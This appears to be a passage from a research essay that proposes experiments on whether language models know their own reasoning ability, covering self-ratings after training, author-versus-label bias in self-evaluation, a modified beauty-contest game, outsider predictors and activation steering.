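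Atkinson and colleagues found that a model could learn new preferences well before it could report them, so researchers should ask for self-ratings at several points during training and for some time after the ability has changed. Which layers they train may also matter. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 couldn't describe its new preferences accurately after Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. If a self-rating doesn't change after one training run, the training method could therefore be the reason.

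Researchers shouldn't reward accurate self-ratings during this training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) rewards them, using questions such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer. In one example, two models said that an edit wouldn't change the answer, but it changed from 623 to 622. Its training made such reports more accurate overall, but the paper acknowledges that its evaluation can't distinguish internal access from cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how models behave.

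Nobody seems to have published the full version of this test, with a change in reasoning ability and a separate rating of other AIs.

### Fix the standard

A model asked "How rational are you?" has to choose its own standard. Researchers can set the standard instead by asking it to predict its score on a separate test for each sense of "rational", such as expected value, calibration or success against a particular group of people.

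A good match between a model's predictions and its scores would still not show self-knowledge. If AI models generally did well on expected value and badly on calibration, a model could predict its own scores from that pattern alone. The test therefore needs two models with opposite strengths.

Suppose Model P scores 90 on expected value and 50 on calibration, while Model Q scores 50 and 90. Both predict that they will score 85 on expected value and 60 on calibration. The same prediction is roughly right for P and badly wrong for Q. If each model instead correctly identified its own weaker area, a shared idea of what AIs are good at couldn't explain the result. Researchers could make such a pair by training two copies of one model differently, which would combine this test with the previous one.

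Zhou and colleagues' benchmark already contains much of the material for such an experiment, because it mixes questionnaires with scored tests. For example, it includes a questionnaire about analytical and intuitive thinking and a cognitive reflection test. Separating the two kinds of result would show whether a model's description of its thinking predicts how well it thinks.

The models should also predict how people would score under each definition. A model might rate itself above people at maximizing expected value but below them at beating human opponents, and a single question about rationality would hide the difference. No published study seems to have compared models' self-ratings with their scores under several fixed definitions in this way. The tests would have to be new, since a model's training data may include published results for models in its family.

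### Cross the author with the label

In this test a model rates written solutions to reasoning problems from 1 to 10. It wrote half of them itself, and people wrote the rest. Half of each group have a true label and half have a false one. These are invented average ratings:

| | Label says "your own" | Label says "a person's" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model wrote it | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| A person wrote it | 6.6 | 5.6 |

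A study that used only true labels would find that the model rated its own work 2.4 points higher (8.0 versus 5.6). The two cells with false labels let researchers divide that gap into parts.

Changing only the label from "a person's" to "your own" adds 1.0 point in both rows. Changing only the true author from a person to the model adds 1.4 points in both columns, but part of this may be because the model's solutions are better. Suppose that independent markers, who don't see the labels, score the model's solutions one point higher on average, and that each extra point from the markers raises the model's rating by 0.8 points when the author and label stay the same. Quality then accounts for 0.8 of the 1.4 points, and authorship for the other 0.6.

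The full gap of 2.4 points therefore consists of 1.0 from the label, 0.8 from quality and 0.6 from authorship. The authorship effect could mean that the model favours its own style, that it recognises its own writing, or that the markers missed a difference in quality. If the model detected the false labels, the label effect would shrink and the authorship effect would grow.

Chae and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which models rated sets of story ingredients labeled "your own" or "another language model". Models gave their own sets an average rating of 4.92 and other models' sets 4.91 when the label was "your own", and 4.50 and 4.48 when it was "another language model". Compared with their ratings of unlabeled sets, six of the ten models gave higher ratings under "your own" and lower ratings under "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings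 under "your own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under "another language model", so the same bias can mean overrating oneself or underrating others.

Their experiment had no human authors and no right answers, and they say it is unclear whether the effect would appear in reasoning tasks with checkable answers. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did use human and AI labels, on literary passages. Both people and a group of 13 models favoured passages with the human label, and the models did so more strongly. The effect persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

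So the label "AI" can lower a model's rating of prose, while in Kim's game it seems to raise the model's estimate of a player's reasoning. A stereotype could produce both effects, since people commonly credit machines with logic and humans with artistic talent.

Labeling texts with real model names would add another complication. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference score for its own texts was about 45 percent without labels but only 11 percent when the labels correctly named the model that wrote each text. Seeing its own name seems to have lowered the score. Labels such as "your own", "another AI model's" and "a person's" avoid this problem, and the second helps separate a model's preference for itself from a preference for AI.

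A label effect can also be justified. If a solution is hard to check, and the model knows that it solves such problems more often than people do, it has good reason to give its own solution some credit. The most informative tasks are therefore ones that people expect AIs to be good at but that this model often gets wrong, such as a certain type of logic problem. On these tasks, a model that knows its own weakness should give lower ratings to solutions labeled "your own", while a model that relies on a stereotype should give them higher ratings. This version also seems not to have been tried.

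### Repair the guessing game

One fix is to run the game with only two players. Guessing zero is then at least as good as any other guess, whatever the opponent does (it is "weakly dominant"), so a belief about the opponent gives no reason to guess anything else. If a model still guesses 20 against one human and 0 against one AI, it may be repeating numbers it associates with the larger game.

The two-player game is also a useful check of ability. Barak and Costa-Gomes used it to identify strong reasoners among their students, and only 6 of the 72 chose 0 in both versions. If a model never chooses 0 there, it may not understand the game well enough for us to learn much from its other guesses. But a model that does understand the game can still guess 20 if it is certain that a human will guess higher, because 20 then wins too.

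Another fix is to change the target. If the winner is whoever guesses closest to 30 plus two thirds of the average, the equilibrium is 90, because two thirds of 90 is 60, and 30 more makes 90. After k steps of reasoning the guess is 90 − 40 × (2/3)^k, so deeper reasoning leads to higher guesses. The table compares this game with the original and with one in which the target is 100 minus two thirds of the average.

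| Steps taken | Two thirds of the average | Two thirds of the average, plus 30 | 100 minus two thirds of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 78.1 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 82.1 | 58.0 |
| without end | 0 | 90 | 60 |

A guess of 20 in the original game corresponds to a guess of 74 in the game with 30 added. If the typical model in Kim's study was acting on its beliefs about depth of reasoning, it should guess about 74 against humans and 90 against AIs. If it had only learned to connect "AI" with low numbers, it should guess lower against AIs than against humans. In the last column, the guesses alternate above and below 60, so neither "go lower" nor "go higher" works as a rule.

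In *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019) tested over 1,000 people on two games with an equilibrium of 60. One was the game in the last column, where people should guess lower if they expect others to guess higher. The other had a target of 20 plus two thirds of the average. In groups of five or more, people guessed closer to 60 in the first game. Researchers can compare AI systems' guesses with these human results.

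Hanaki and colleagues also left each player's own number out of the average, which removes the need to correct for group size. The prompt must state the order of operations, because adding 30 before taking two thirds makes the equilibrium 60 instead of 90.

Zhang and Sarkar tested models on a similar task, an auction in which each further step of reasoning leads to a higher bid. They also changed the numbers in a well-known game so that the published solution was no longer the best. But they didn't test what models assume about AIs.

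The new target can expose a learned link between "AI" and low numbers, but not a stereotype that AIs are rational. A model with that stereotype would guess 90 against AIs, as a model with accurate self-knowledge might. To distinguish the stereotype from self-knowledge, researchers could train a model to stop after two steps, so that its copies guess about 72. Only a model that relies on the stereotype should still expect 90 from "AI models like you".

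Researchers could tell the model that the other players are "Tarvins", a made-up word. The model can't have read anything about how Tarvins play, so its guess against them would provide the neutral baseline that Kim's study lacked. Researchers could then add one fact at a time, first that Tarvins are AI models and then that they are AI models like the one answering. A separate prompt would say that Tarvins are AI models that all think alike. If "all think alike" changes the guess as much as "like you" does, the model is probably responding to how predictable the opponents are, without using any view of itself.

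Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran an experiment close to the "like you" comparison. Models had to name something, such as a city, and earned a reward for either matching or avoiding another player's answer. The researchers told them that the other player was either an identical copy or "another person". The description considerably changed what the models wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results. So a model's statement that its opponents will reason as it does may have little influence on its guess. The comparison also changed two things at once, since a copy is both an AI and similar to the model.

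As in Kim's study, a model that already expects 90 from other AIs still can't show a higher opinion of its own kind by guessing differently. Barak and Costa-Gomes had students predict other people's choices by distributing 17 tokens, one for each other participant in the session, over 20 ranges of numbers. A model could do the same. It might guess 90 in both cases but put 12 tokens in the range containing 90 for other AIs and all 17 there for models like itself. Researchers should report the guesses too, because Sobotka and colleagues found that the beliefs models state are only weakly connected to how they play.

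### Give an outsider the same evidence

Experiments should give another model the same questions and records and have it predict the same results. Blandfort and Pawar have made this comparison for behaviour. They gave each model a record of its behaviour in some situations and had it predict its behaviour in others. Its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.19, while those of an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records. When the models got the exact test questions instead, their answers correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

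How much such a result means depends on how different the models are. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between its results and the average results of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that random noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is about 0.56.

They found that the share specific to one model was only about 0.04 for which academic subjects a model does well in, compared with about 0.97 for whether it follows the rules when acting as an agent. With a share that small, a tie on academic subjects is weak evidence about self-knowledge. This may partly explain the near tie that Xiao and colleagues found on an academic exam, but they also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families.

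For ratings of rationality, the best outsider may be a copy of the model from before the ability training. It would have almost the same general knowledge and way of reading questions. If the trained model predicted its own new results better than the old copy did from the same evidence, the advantage would have to come from something the training changed. But if self-knowledge comes from reading one's own work, as Carruthers's view allows, the old copy could predict those results equally well by reading the same work.

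### Look for the rating inside the network

Researchers could also use the copies from the ability test to find an internal representation of ability. They would record the activations of strong, average and weak copies as each estimates its score, and look for a pattern that gets stronger with ability. They would then add this pattern to the average copy's activations. If the pattern represents the model's own ability, the copy's self-rating should rise while its performance on the puzzles stays the same.

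A pattern that makes the model give higher numbers in general would have the same effect, so the model should also answer control questions. Its ratings of other AIs and of the puzzles' difficulty shouldn't change, nor should its estimate of something unrelated, such as Oslo's population.

Atkinson and colleagues' work on preferences comes closest, but it tests a different connection. In their accurate models, choosing and reporting relied on similar parts of the network, which suggests a common cause. Altering a common cause should change both the choice and the report. If a model instead has a separate representation of its ability, altering that representation should change the self-rating without changing the ability. A convincing experiment would also have to show that training that changes the ability changes the representation. Otherwise, the model would have a stored image of itself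 that could be out of date.

No published study seems to have altered a model's internal representation of its general reasoning ability. A failed attempt would also be hard to interpret. When Sobotka and colleagues altered models' internal beliefs about a game, the effects were weak, and they couldn't tell where the process broke down. Researchers might similarly find a real representation of ability but alter it in the wrong place.

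### Which results would settle the dispute?

The possible results are easier to compare with a simple formula:

self-rating = a × measured ability + b × label + c

Here a is how much the self-rating changes with ability, after subtracting any change in the model's ratings of other AIs. The label is 1 when the prompt says "AI" or "your own" and 0 when it doesn't, so b is the effect of those words. The constant c is the rating the model would give if ability and the label were both 0.

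If the self-knowledge reading is right, a will be well above 0 and b will be close to 0, except where the label carries accurate information. The best evidence for this reading would be three results together: trained copies raise or lower their self-ratings in line with their new scores, models with opposite strengths each identify their own weak point, and the label "your own" lowers ratings on tasks where the model does worse than people. A model applying a fixed idea of AI couldn't produce all three. The internal test isn't necessary for this reading, but it would matter to anyone who thinks self-knowledge requires introspection in the strong sense.

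If the built-in-criteria reading is right, a will be close to 0 and b will be large. Self-ratings would stay the same after large changes in ability, even long after the training, but would change with the label. Unchanged self-ratings would count as evidence only if the test could have detected a change. To check this, researchers could tell a copy of the model its true score. If its self-rating changes when it is told the score but not after the training, the scale can register a change and the model probably lacked the information.

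In a mixed result, both a and b would be above 0. Suppose a copy's accuracy falls by 40 points and its self-rating falls by 10 points more than its rating of other AIs, so a is 0.25. If changing the label moves the rating by 20 points, the model has some information about itself but gives more weight to the label.

Each reading could also be right about a different judgement. A model whose reasoning gets worse might lower its estimate for particular puzzles but still rank AIs above people and its own kind above other AIs. If researchers could run only one of these tests, the ability test with a separate rating of other AIs would probably be the most useful, because it changes the model's ability, and the two readings disagree about whether the model's self-rating depends on that ability.
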